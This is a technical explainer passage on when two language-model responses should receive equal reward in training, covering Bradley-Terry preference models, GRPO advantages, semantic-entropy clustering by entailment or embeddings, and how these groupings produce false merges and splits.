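# Deciding When Two Model Responses Should Count as Equally Good

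## What does it mean for two responses to be equally good?

A language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so it can give many different responses, or complete outputs, to the same prompt. After training the model to predict text, developers train it on its own responses. Each response gets a number called the reward, and training makes responses with a high reward more probable. Between two responses, training favours the one with the higher reward, or neither if the rewards are equal. A person or a program therefore has to decide when two responses that look different deserve the same reward.

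For a sum this is easy. A program compares the final figure with the known answer and returns 1 or 0, and every correct solution gets the same reward whatever its wording. Most of what people ask a language model has no such checker, and even a plain factual question can be awkward. Take "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult?" According to the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026, an adult may take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, should leave at least four hours between doses, and should not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, gives the same limit as 4,000 mg a day. Suppose a model produces four responses:

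- a bare answer: "4,000 mg."
- a full answer: "4,000 mg in 24 hours, which is eight 500 mg tablets. Leave at least four hours between doses. Taking more can damage your liver."
- a rambling answer, which spends three paragraphs on brand names and the uses of painkillers before it arrives at 4,000 mg.
- a wrong answer: "8,000 mg."

A pharmacist marking for correctness would pass three of these responses and fail the wrong one. A pharmacist marking for usefulness would probably rank the full answer first and criticize the rambling one. Both standards are reasonable, so "equally good" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which standard applies. We also can't reliably judge whether responses are equally good by how similar they look. The bare answer and the wrong answer differ by a single digit, but the wrong one recommends twice the safe limit.

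The other example is simpler, but harder for any method based on meaning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark for the models that score responses, includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless incorrect ones. "Red" and "green" have different meanings, but there is no reason to reward one above the other.

### From human comparisons to a reward

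When no program can check the answer, the reward usually comes from human judgement. Lambert (2025) describes the basic three-step procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Raters compare responses because comparing is easier than scoring. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

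A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring response. The chance falls to 73% for a gap of 1 and to exactly 50% for a gap of zero. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

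So the formula already defines two responses as equally good when raters split evenly between them. This definition is rather thin, because raters split evenly both when none of them cares which response wins and when half of them firmly want the liver warning and the other half firmly want it gone. A single comparison reveals even less. Zhao gives an example with nearly the same difference as the full and bare answers about paracetamol, in which a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity.

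The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the paracetamol question would change none of the predicted choices, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information, and scores on different prompts are not comparable. Responses to the same prompt that had equal rewards before the shift would still have equal rewards after it. It therefore makes sense to ask whether two responses to the same question deserve the same reward, but much less sense to ask this about responses to different questions.

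Reward models do not always give equal scores to responses that are obviously equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. One response was "Color cinematography" and another was "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct and mean the same thing, but the reward model scored the first 7.469 and the second 7.719, even though the passage uses the first phrase. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.25 predicts that 56% of raters would choose the second response. One of the training methods compared in the paper treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as winner and loser, and would use this pair to widen the gap further. This is a single case, picked to illustrate the fault, so it does not show how common the fault is. But reward models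 return scores with several decimal places, so exact ties between different texts will be rare unless something is done to produce them.

### From a reward to a change in the model

The language model under training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Many current methods of training it judge a response against its neighbours. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the source of the standard version: the policy produces a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

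$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used groups of 64. If the four paracetamol answers form a group, with a reward of 1 for the right figure and 0 for the wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The bare, full and rambling answers are all correct, so each gets the same advantage of about +0.58, while the wrong answer gets about −1.73. Some later variants subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. This changes the size of the advantages, but the three correct answers still get equal ones.

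*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a group of responses contributes no advantage signal if all its rewards are identical, because every advantage is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the responses were wrong. Giving a full answer and a rambling one the same reward therefore means that the model will learn nothing from the difference between them.

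GRPO and its relatives usually include a second ingredient, a charge for moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few responses that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them.

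The best solution to this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same, but they don't become equally likely. If "red" and "green" earn the same reward and "red" was three times as likely before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) contrast this with a rival training method that lacks this property. Actual training runs seldom reach the ideal solution, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues accept that methods such as GRPO tend in practice to concentrate on fewer kinds of response.

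### Classes of equal reward, and the proposal to build them from meaning

Sorting responses into groups so that each response belongs to exactly one group requires what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, lists the three properties for the case of texts. The relation must be reflexive, so that every text is equivalent to itself. It must be symmetric: if one text is equivalent to another, the second is equivalent to the first. And it must be transitive, so that if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$. Without transitivity there would be no right place for $b$, which would belong with both $a$ and $c$ although those two belong apart. (Human judgements that neither of two responses is better can fail in just this way.)

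Many relations meet the three conditions. Liu mentions having identical characters, which is far too strict for most purposes; receiving the same score from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses); and having the same truth conditions, which makes "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive" equivalent. On this account, the choice depends on what the user needs. That seems right, but it has the awkward consequence that "means the same as" and "deserves the same reward as" can both be equivalence relations and still group the same responses differently.

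A reward equivalence class is a set of responses to one prompt that should all receive the same reward. The word "should" carries the weight. Any reward function already divides responses into sets with equal scores, because equality between numbers is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, but the reward model that scored the two colour-film answers 0.25 apart put them in different sets when they belonged in one. (In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which follows *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), "reward equivalence class" means a set of reward functions that induce the same preferences, which is a different matter.)

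The proposal examined here is to derive these classes from meaning. A method samples several responses to a prompt, judges which of them mean the same thing, and treats each resulting set, called a meaning cluster, as a class of equal reward. The technique comes from research on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers disagree. It is appealing because wording can sway reward models, as in the colour-film case, and a grouping that ignored wording would remove that error.

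Researchers already train models on rewards of this kind. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) groups responses into clusters by meaning and describes the clusters as equivalence classes. It counts two responses as equivalent when a smaller model trained to recognise entailment judges that each entails the other. It then derives a reward for GRPO from the clusters, assuming that a larger cluster reflects higher confidence. *ActionOPD* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with a teacher model. It draws three responses from the teacher and, unless a reply matches one of them outright, asks a language model whether the two share the same intent and factual content. The first match earns a full unit of reward, and each further match earns a smaller bonus. One of its examples pairs "Basic-economy tickets cannot be changed" with "Changes are not permitted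 for basic-economy tickets". Either sentence would serve a customer equally well, so the proposal looks sound for pairs like this.

A way of clustering responses is sound in general only if responses in the same cluster are equally good and equally good responses are not separated unnecessarily. Putting responses that differ in the relevant respect in the same cluster is a false merge, and putting responses that are alike in that respect in different clusters is a false split.

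The "relevant respect" needs care because a grouping can be correct about meaning and wrong about reward. A method that puts "4,000 mg" and "8,000 mg" in one cluster is wrong about their meaning, and a better method would fix the error. A method that groups the rambling answer with the bare one because both give the same figure may be doing exactly what its designers intended. Whether that is a false merge depends on whether the reward is supposed to measure correctness or usefulness. Better detection of meaning can't fix the false split in the rainbow question, because the seven colours do have different meanings. A perfect method would return seven clusters, although the answers should count as one class for the reward.

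Unlike a false merge, a false split can also be corrected when rewards are assigned. It does no harm if the separated classes receive the same reward, as they would from a checker that gave 1 to any colour of the rainbow. It does harm when the reward depends on the cluster itself. If eight samples contain "red" five times, "green" twice and "violet" once, a reward that grows with cluster size favours "red" only because the model said it most often. A false merge cannot be corrected this way because every response in a class gets the same reward. If "4,000 mg" and "8,000 mg" share a class, at least one of them gets the wrong reward.

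## How do methods group responses by meaning?

Most methods that group responses by meaning start from entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The daily limit is eight 500 mg tablets" entails "There is a daily limit", but not the other way round. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (a "neutral" pair). Researchers usually give this task to a small language model trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled, most often DeBERTa-large trained on the MNLI dataset.

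Two texts that mean the same thing should entail each other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this test, called bidirectional entailment, to cluster a model's answers. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass the test. The paper also puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

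Applied strictly, bidirectional entailment separates the full and bare paracetamol answers, even though a pharmacist marking for correctness would pass both. The full answer entails the bare one, since both give 4,000 mg. But the bare answer doesn't entail the full one, because someone could accept the figure and reject the warning about the liver. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report a real case of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers in different clusters, although the difference probably didn't matter to the question.

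### The greedy clustering procedure

The 2023 and 2024 papers use essentially the same procedure:

1. Sample several responses to one prompt, typically ten.
2. Put the first response in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next response and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Run the NLI model twice, once in each direction.
4. If the model returns "entailment" both times, add the response to that cluster. Otherwise try the next cluster.
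5. If no cluster matches, open a new one. Repeat from step 3 until every response has a place.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it places each response once and never revisits the decision. Comparing a response with only the first member of each cluster saves a lot of work, but it relies on equivalence being transitive, so that a response that matches the first member also matches all the others. NLI models sometimes accept pairs that are not quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters might therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, though they noticed no problem when they inspected the results.

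The order matters more if the test is looser. For short factual claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues accepted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would reunite the bare and full paracetamol answers, but the relation is no longer transitive. Take three answers:

- "4,000 mg."
- "4,000 mg, with at least four hours between doses."
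- "4,000 mg, because more can damage your liver."

If the bare figure comes first, both longer answers join its cluster because each entails it. If the answer about spacing comes first, the bare figure joins its cluster, but the liver answer starts a second one because neither longer answer entails the other. The order may matter little for a statistic averaged over thousands of questions, but it would matter more for a reward attached to each cluster, because a response's reward could then depend on when the model produced it.

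### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues clustered answers by meaning to measure how much a model's answers disagree. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, comes to 0.94 over these three strings. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". If we combine the two Paris answers, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

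The result is the semantic entropy. For a prompt $x$ and meaning clusters $C$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\ln p(C \mid x), \qquad p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x),$$

where $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of response $s$, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody can list every possible response, so in practice the sums run over the sampled ones. Long responses also have tiny probabilities simply because they multiply more factors together. Many researchers therefore use the average log-probability per token instead, an adjustment that Farquhar and colleagues admit has little theoretical justification. They then rescale the cluster probabilities so that they add up to one.

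Some commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a "discrete" version that only counts responses. If $n_k$ of $N$ samples fall in cluster $k$, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{N}.$$

Suppose ten short answers to the paracetamol question fall into three clusters. Six give 4,000 mg, three give 3,000 mg and one gives 8,000 mg. The semantic entropy is

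$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with a single meaning would score zero, and ten answers with ten meanings would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by taking an unweighted average of $-\ln p(C \mid x)$ over the clusters, so a cluster of one response counted as much as a cluster of six. For cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34 nats, which is more than the maximum possible entropy for three clusters (1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely). The 2024 paper's main estimator weights each cluster by its probability.

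Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-based version worked about as well as the probability-based one. Both tend to underestimate entropy when samples are few, because some of the meanings a model could express never turn up. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show this for ten samples in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They borrow a correction from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. The correction uses the number of clusters with only one member. The paracetamol example has one such cluster among ten samples, so the estimated number of meanings rises from 3 to $3 \times 10/9$, or about 3.3.

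### What the method was made for

Semantic entropy was designed to detect unreliable answers. Farquhar and colleagues focused on what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the same model gives a different one when asked again. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A model that has learned the answer should repeat it in different words, while one that answers arbitrarily should give answers with different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues saw this pattern in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where ten sampled answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

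Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering. In *BEACON* (2026), a system that combines many signals to detect errors across different models, the entropy of NLI clusters was the most useful single signal but scored only 0.595 by itself.

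Grouping responses by meaning doesn't rank one above another. Semantic entropy is a property of a prompt and a model, and it doesn't depend on which cluster is right. If six of the ten paracetamol answers had been 8,000 mg and one had been 4,000 mg, the entropy would still be 0.90. If all ten had been 8,000 mg, it would be zero, the score of a perfectly consistent model. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. McCabe and colleagues add that such scores are better understood as indicators of semantic diversity than as measures of error. Nobody designed the clusters to serve as classes of equal reward.

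### Asking a language model instead

The original method is still widely used. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, runs the greedy procedure with a newer DeBERTa model and puts the prompt before each response. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps the older DeBERTa-large and weights the clusters by probability. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for error detection, uses the count-based form and divides the result by its highest possible value, which would turn 0.90 into 0.39.

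There are now several alternatives to the NLI model. In the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) list an LLM judge and embedding similarity alongside bidirectional entailment as ways to define sameness of meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) distinguish the part of a method that compares two answers from the part that combines the comparisons into a score. They argue that researchers have innovated mostly in the combining and have used existing tools for the comparison. The comparison matters even more for reward classes because it determines which responses count as the same.

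Replacing the NLI model with an LLM judge changes little if the judge still tests for entailment. For most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or was neutral. They chose it over DeBERTa because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Some later prompts use a different test. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks whether two answers "give the same answer to the question", yes or no. The full and bare paracetamol answers fail mutual entailment, but they should pass this test because both give 4,000 mg. The method also takes the most probable responses first and compares each new one with the most probable member of every existing cluster, so the result depends less on sampling order.

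A judge can also sort all the responses in a single call. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists the candidates in one prompt and has the judge give each a single cluster number, which avoids conflicting pairwise verdicts. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts as equivalent to the flat statement. That may be right for measuring agreement about facts, but a reward based on these clusters could not distinguish an answer that expresses uncertainty from one that doesn't.

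### Embeddings and thresholds

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each list defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest rule treats two responses as the same in meaning if the cosine between their embeddings is above a chosen threshold.

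This rule isn't transitive either. If the threshold is 0.9 and three responses have embeddings that point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, neighbouring responses have a cosine of 0.94 and count as the same, but the outer two have a cosine of 0.77 and don't. A clustering algorithm has to settle such cases. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses hierarchical clustering, which merges nearby responses step by step up to a set distance. It then gives each response a degree of membership in every cluster, so a response between two meanings can count partly towards both.

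*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) embeds each answer together with its question and groups the embeddings with K-medoids, which builds each cluster around one of the answers. The method tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any grouping that contains a loose cluster, and chooses among the rest by how compact and well separated the clusters are. It predicted errors with the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so predicting errors well doesn't require an NLI model.

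That result is weaker evidence about sameness of meaning, because Raveendran and colleagues tuned the limit on looseness separately for each model and dataset to best predict wrong answers. The average limit ranged from 0.11 for one model to 0.23 for another. The same two answers could therefore share a cluster for one model but not for the other, even though their meanings were unchanged.

Any method that groups responses by the distance between their embeddings assumes that this distance reflects the difference that matters. A general-purpose encoder represents the topic and wording of a whole text, so two answers that differ only in saying "4,000 mg" or "8,000 mg" can have similar embeddings. Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder that takes each answer together with the question. They sampled answers from a language model and used an LLM judge to mark each one right or wrong.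 They then trained the encoder to place correct answers to the same question close together and to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Replacing the usual comparison in existing methods with this encoder improved error detection in 120 of 126 settings.

Hoche and colleagues state that the training assumes all correct answers to a question belong to the same class. This works for questions with one right answer. On the rainbow question, it would put "red" and "green" in one class even though they differ in meaning. A reward for correctness should group them this way, so the encoder is trained on something closer to equal correctness than equal meaning.

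### Using every comparison

A single wrong comparison can make the greedy procedure misplace a response. Suppose the six answers that give 4,000 mg all mean the same thing, and the judge gets one of their 15 pairs wrong. If that pair includes the first member of the cluster, the other answer in the pair is left out, even though it would have matched the remaining four.

Liu proposes a method in which an LLM judge compares every pair of responses, and each "yes" becomes a link in a network. Spectral clustering then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. It computes the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the network, uses them to give each response a position, and groups responses whose positions are close. One missing link among 15 would normally make little difference to the groups.

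Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the error the judge introduces into the entropy shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, and that the judge links equivalent pairs with one probability and other pairs with another. If a judge consistently failed to match long answers with short ones, its mistakes would form a pattern in the network that the algorithm could treat as a real difference in meaning. The method also needs the number of clusters, although Liu describes a way to estimate it from the data.

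Other methods do without clusters altogether. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that hard clusters separate "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". They use an NLI model to give each pair of responses a weight. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. If the NLI model judged them correctly, the full and bare paracetamol answers would get 1.5 out of a possible 2, while the bare and wrong answers would get 0. A further step turns these weights into a matrix $K$ of similarities, called a kernel, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics,

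$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$.

For example, if two responses have similarity $c$, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. When the responses are unrelated ($c=0$), the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two separate clusters. When they are identical ($c=1$), it is zero. At $c=0.5$ it is 0.56, a value that hard clustering of two equally weighted responses cannot produce. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case in which responses in different clusters have no similarity.

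With Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, kernel language entropy raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84, and it generally did better than semantic entropy across 60 combinations of model and dataset. But it outputs a single number for the whole set of responses, so anyone who wanted classes of equal reward would still have to decide where to divide the responses, a decision the method was designed to avoid.

### What the comparisons cost

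The methods differ widely in how often they run a model. In the 6-3-1 example, the greedy procedure makes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on which meanings appear first, and each comparison takes two runs of the NLI model. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would compare all 45 pairs. An encoder needs only one run per response, after which comparing the embeddings is simple arithmetic. The table shows how the number of runs grows as the group increases from ten responses to 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*.

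| Method | Model runs, 10 responses | Model runs, 64 responses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy NLI clustering, worst case | 90 | 4,032 | clusters |
| Spectral clustering, one verdict per pair | 45 | 2,016 | clusters |
| Kernel language entropy | 90 | 4,032 | one graded score |
| Embeddings | 10 | 64 | clusters |
| LLM judge sorting all responses at once | 1 long run | 1 very long run | clusters |

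Hoche and colleagues call the pairwise comparisons a bottleneck, but Kuhn and colleagues thought they took little computation, since DeBERTa compares two answers faster than a large model generates one token. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, agree that generating the responses takes the most computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, say it takes five to ten times as much as generating a single answer. They avoid generating several responses by training a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the semantic entropy will be high, but this produces no clusters.

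These views mostly concern a model that is answering users, where the extra responses exist only to measure uncertainty. GRPO already generates a group of responses to every prompt, so in training only the comparisons add computation. The greedy procedure remains manageable when there are few meanings. With three clusters, for example, 64 responses need fewer than 400 NLI runs. The number of runs approaches the worst case on open-ended prompts, where nearly every response may have a different meaning.

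## How often do these groupings go wrong, and how does style mislead them?

Style can cause two kinds of grouping error. Extra words can lead an NLI model to separate answers that agree (a false split), and shared words can lead an encoder to join answers that conflict (a false merge). Whether a reward should ignore style is a separate question from whether a method can recover meaning despite it.

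### Comparison with clusters made by people

The most direct test is to have a person group the responses and see how closely each method's groups match. McCabe and colleagues did this with 131 questions that each have several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning, finding several meanings for some questions and only one for others.

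The table gives two measures. Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that the method and the annotator both grouped together or both kept apart. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information one grouping gives about the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The embedding rows use DBSCAN, an algorithm that grows a cluster by adding responses that lie close to those already in it.

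| Method | Agreement, several meanings | NMI, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning | NMI, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge of entailment | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| NLI model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Even the better methods disagreed with the annotator on about 15% of pairs when the answers had several meanings. Embeddings did nearly as well as entailment with a cosine threshold of 0.95, but the clusters lost most of their information when the threshold was lowered to 0.85. Agreement fell much less than NMI, because a method that groups nearly all answers together is still right about the pairs that belong together.

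When all the responses share one meaning, the only possible error is a false split. On those questions, the NLI model wrongly separated 11% of pairs and the LLM judge 20%. A small number of stray responses can produce these rates. Leaving six out of 100 responses outside the main cluster separates 11% of the pairs, and leaving out eleven separates 20%.

These figures need some caution because they rest on a single annotator and one of them is odd. When every response to a question has the same meaning, a looser threshold should not lower agreement, yet agreement on these questions fell from 0.80 to 0.76 when the required cosine dropped from 0.90 to 0.85. All the questions also call for answers of a few words, which leaves little room for style to vary.

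Grouping can look more accurate on short factual questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Lamb and colleagues that found LLM judges to be about 94% accurate. Most of the errors were wordy refusals to answer that the judges wrongly put in separate groups, so length caused errors even on these questions.

Open-ended questions may have no single correct grouping to compare with. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, accepts that several groupings can be valid, depending on how abstractly one reads the answers. Its prompt tells GPT-5-mini to group two answers together if they express the same core clinical idea, which includes naming the same drug or class of drug. Answers recommending ibuprofen and naproxen could therefore share a cluster, since both drugs belong to the same class. The researchers inspected 50 clusters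 to confirm that the responses inside each were similar. This check can find false merges but not false splits, because the responses that should have been included are in other clusters.

### What the comparison tools respond to

Hoche and colleagues tested the comparisons themselves. They call the step that compares two answers to a question $x$ the operator, $s$, and the step that turns the matrix of results into a score the aggregator, $F$:

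$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S).$$

The probability-based and count-based versions of semantic entropy use the same operator and differ only in the aggregator, so they share all of the operator's errors.

The test uses four sets of answer pairs built from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions. Three have 1,000 pairs each, and the set with shared endings has 491 because few natural answers disagree on the fact but end in the same four words.

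| Example of a pair | Same answer? | Operator | Mean similarity | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence crediting *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin, and the same sentence crediting Alfred Wallace | no | sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" | no | hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds the year of publication | yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
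| "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" | yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

To make the Darwin pairs, the researchers had a language model replace only the correct fact in answers that contained it. The sentence encoder still gave the pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, because the topic and almost all the words were unchanged. Hoche and colleagues read the hidden states, which are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, at the last token of each answer. There, the shared ending had more influence than the name at the start.

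The NLI model made the opposite mistake. The third set pairs the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest. Rejecting these pairs is partly justified, because the longer answer contains more information. But the score averages the probability of entailment in the two directions, and the long answer plainly entails the short one, so a model that accepted only this direction would score 0.5. The actual average of 0.29 means that the model often missed even the entailment that holds. Rejecting pairs in the fourth set doesn't have the same justification, because the full sentence and the bare answer give the same fact.

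Small changes of wording can have the same effect. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs that fail bidirectional entailment under DeBERTa:

- One answer says that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the other that they provide energy to cells "in the body".
- One says that heated ice eventually boils after becoming water, and the other that it melts into water before boiling.
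- Both say that mammals are warm-blooded and have hair, but one adds humans and dogs as examples.

The ice pair is the clearest error, since both answers describe the same events and differ only in order. In the mammal pair, the added examples are true but do not follow from the other answer, so the pair correctly fails strict entailment, though that test is stricter than most users need.

Grewal and colleagues recommend embeddings because the three pairs have cosines of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.93. In the other paper, the Darwin and Wallace pair has a cosine of 0.91. The two papers used different encoders, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a threshold that accepted the ice pair at 0.89 could easily accept a pair that names two different authors.

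Their error-detection results are consistent with embeddings producing fewer false splits and more false merges, although detecting errors is only an indirect test of this. On NQ-Open with Llama 3.1 8B, a score based on average cosine accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones as reliable, compared with 65% and 17% for semantic entropy.

The better clustering method may therefore depend on the form of the answers. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared embeddings and NLI on questions about medical images. Embeddings often worked better on concise, label-style answers, while NLI kept an advantage on longer answers in full sentences. A developer who changes the instruction about length could thus need a different clustering method, even if the questions stay the same.

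### How similar are responses with different ideas?

Embeddings have more trouble with open-ended prompts because every response shares the prompt's topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much similarity comes from the prompt alone, in order to check an earlier paper's claim that language models converge on the same few ideas. The earlier paper treated a cosine above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used pairs of responses to different prompts as its baseline. Such pairs have a median cosine of about 0.11, so almost any two responses to the same prompt would look alike by comparison.

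Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt. One metaphor might describe time as a river, for example, and another as a thief stealing hours. They identified different ideas in two ways, using responses collected from 43 models for the earlier paper. For 15 prompts, a language model labelled the core idea of each of 100 responses per prompt. For 50 prompts, an algorithm clustered the responses' embeddings.

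| How the ideas were separated | Median cosine | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a language model | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |

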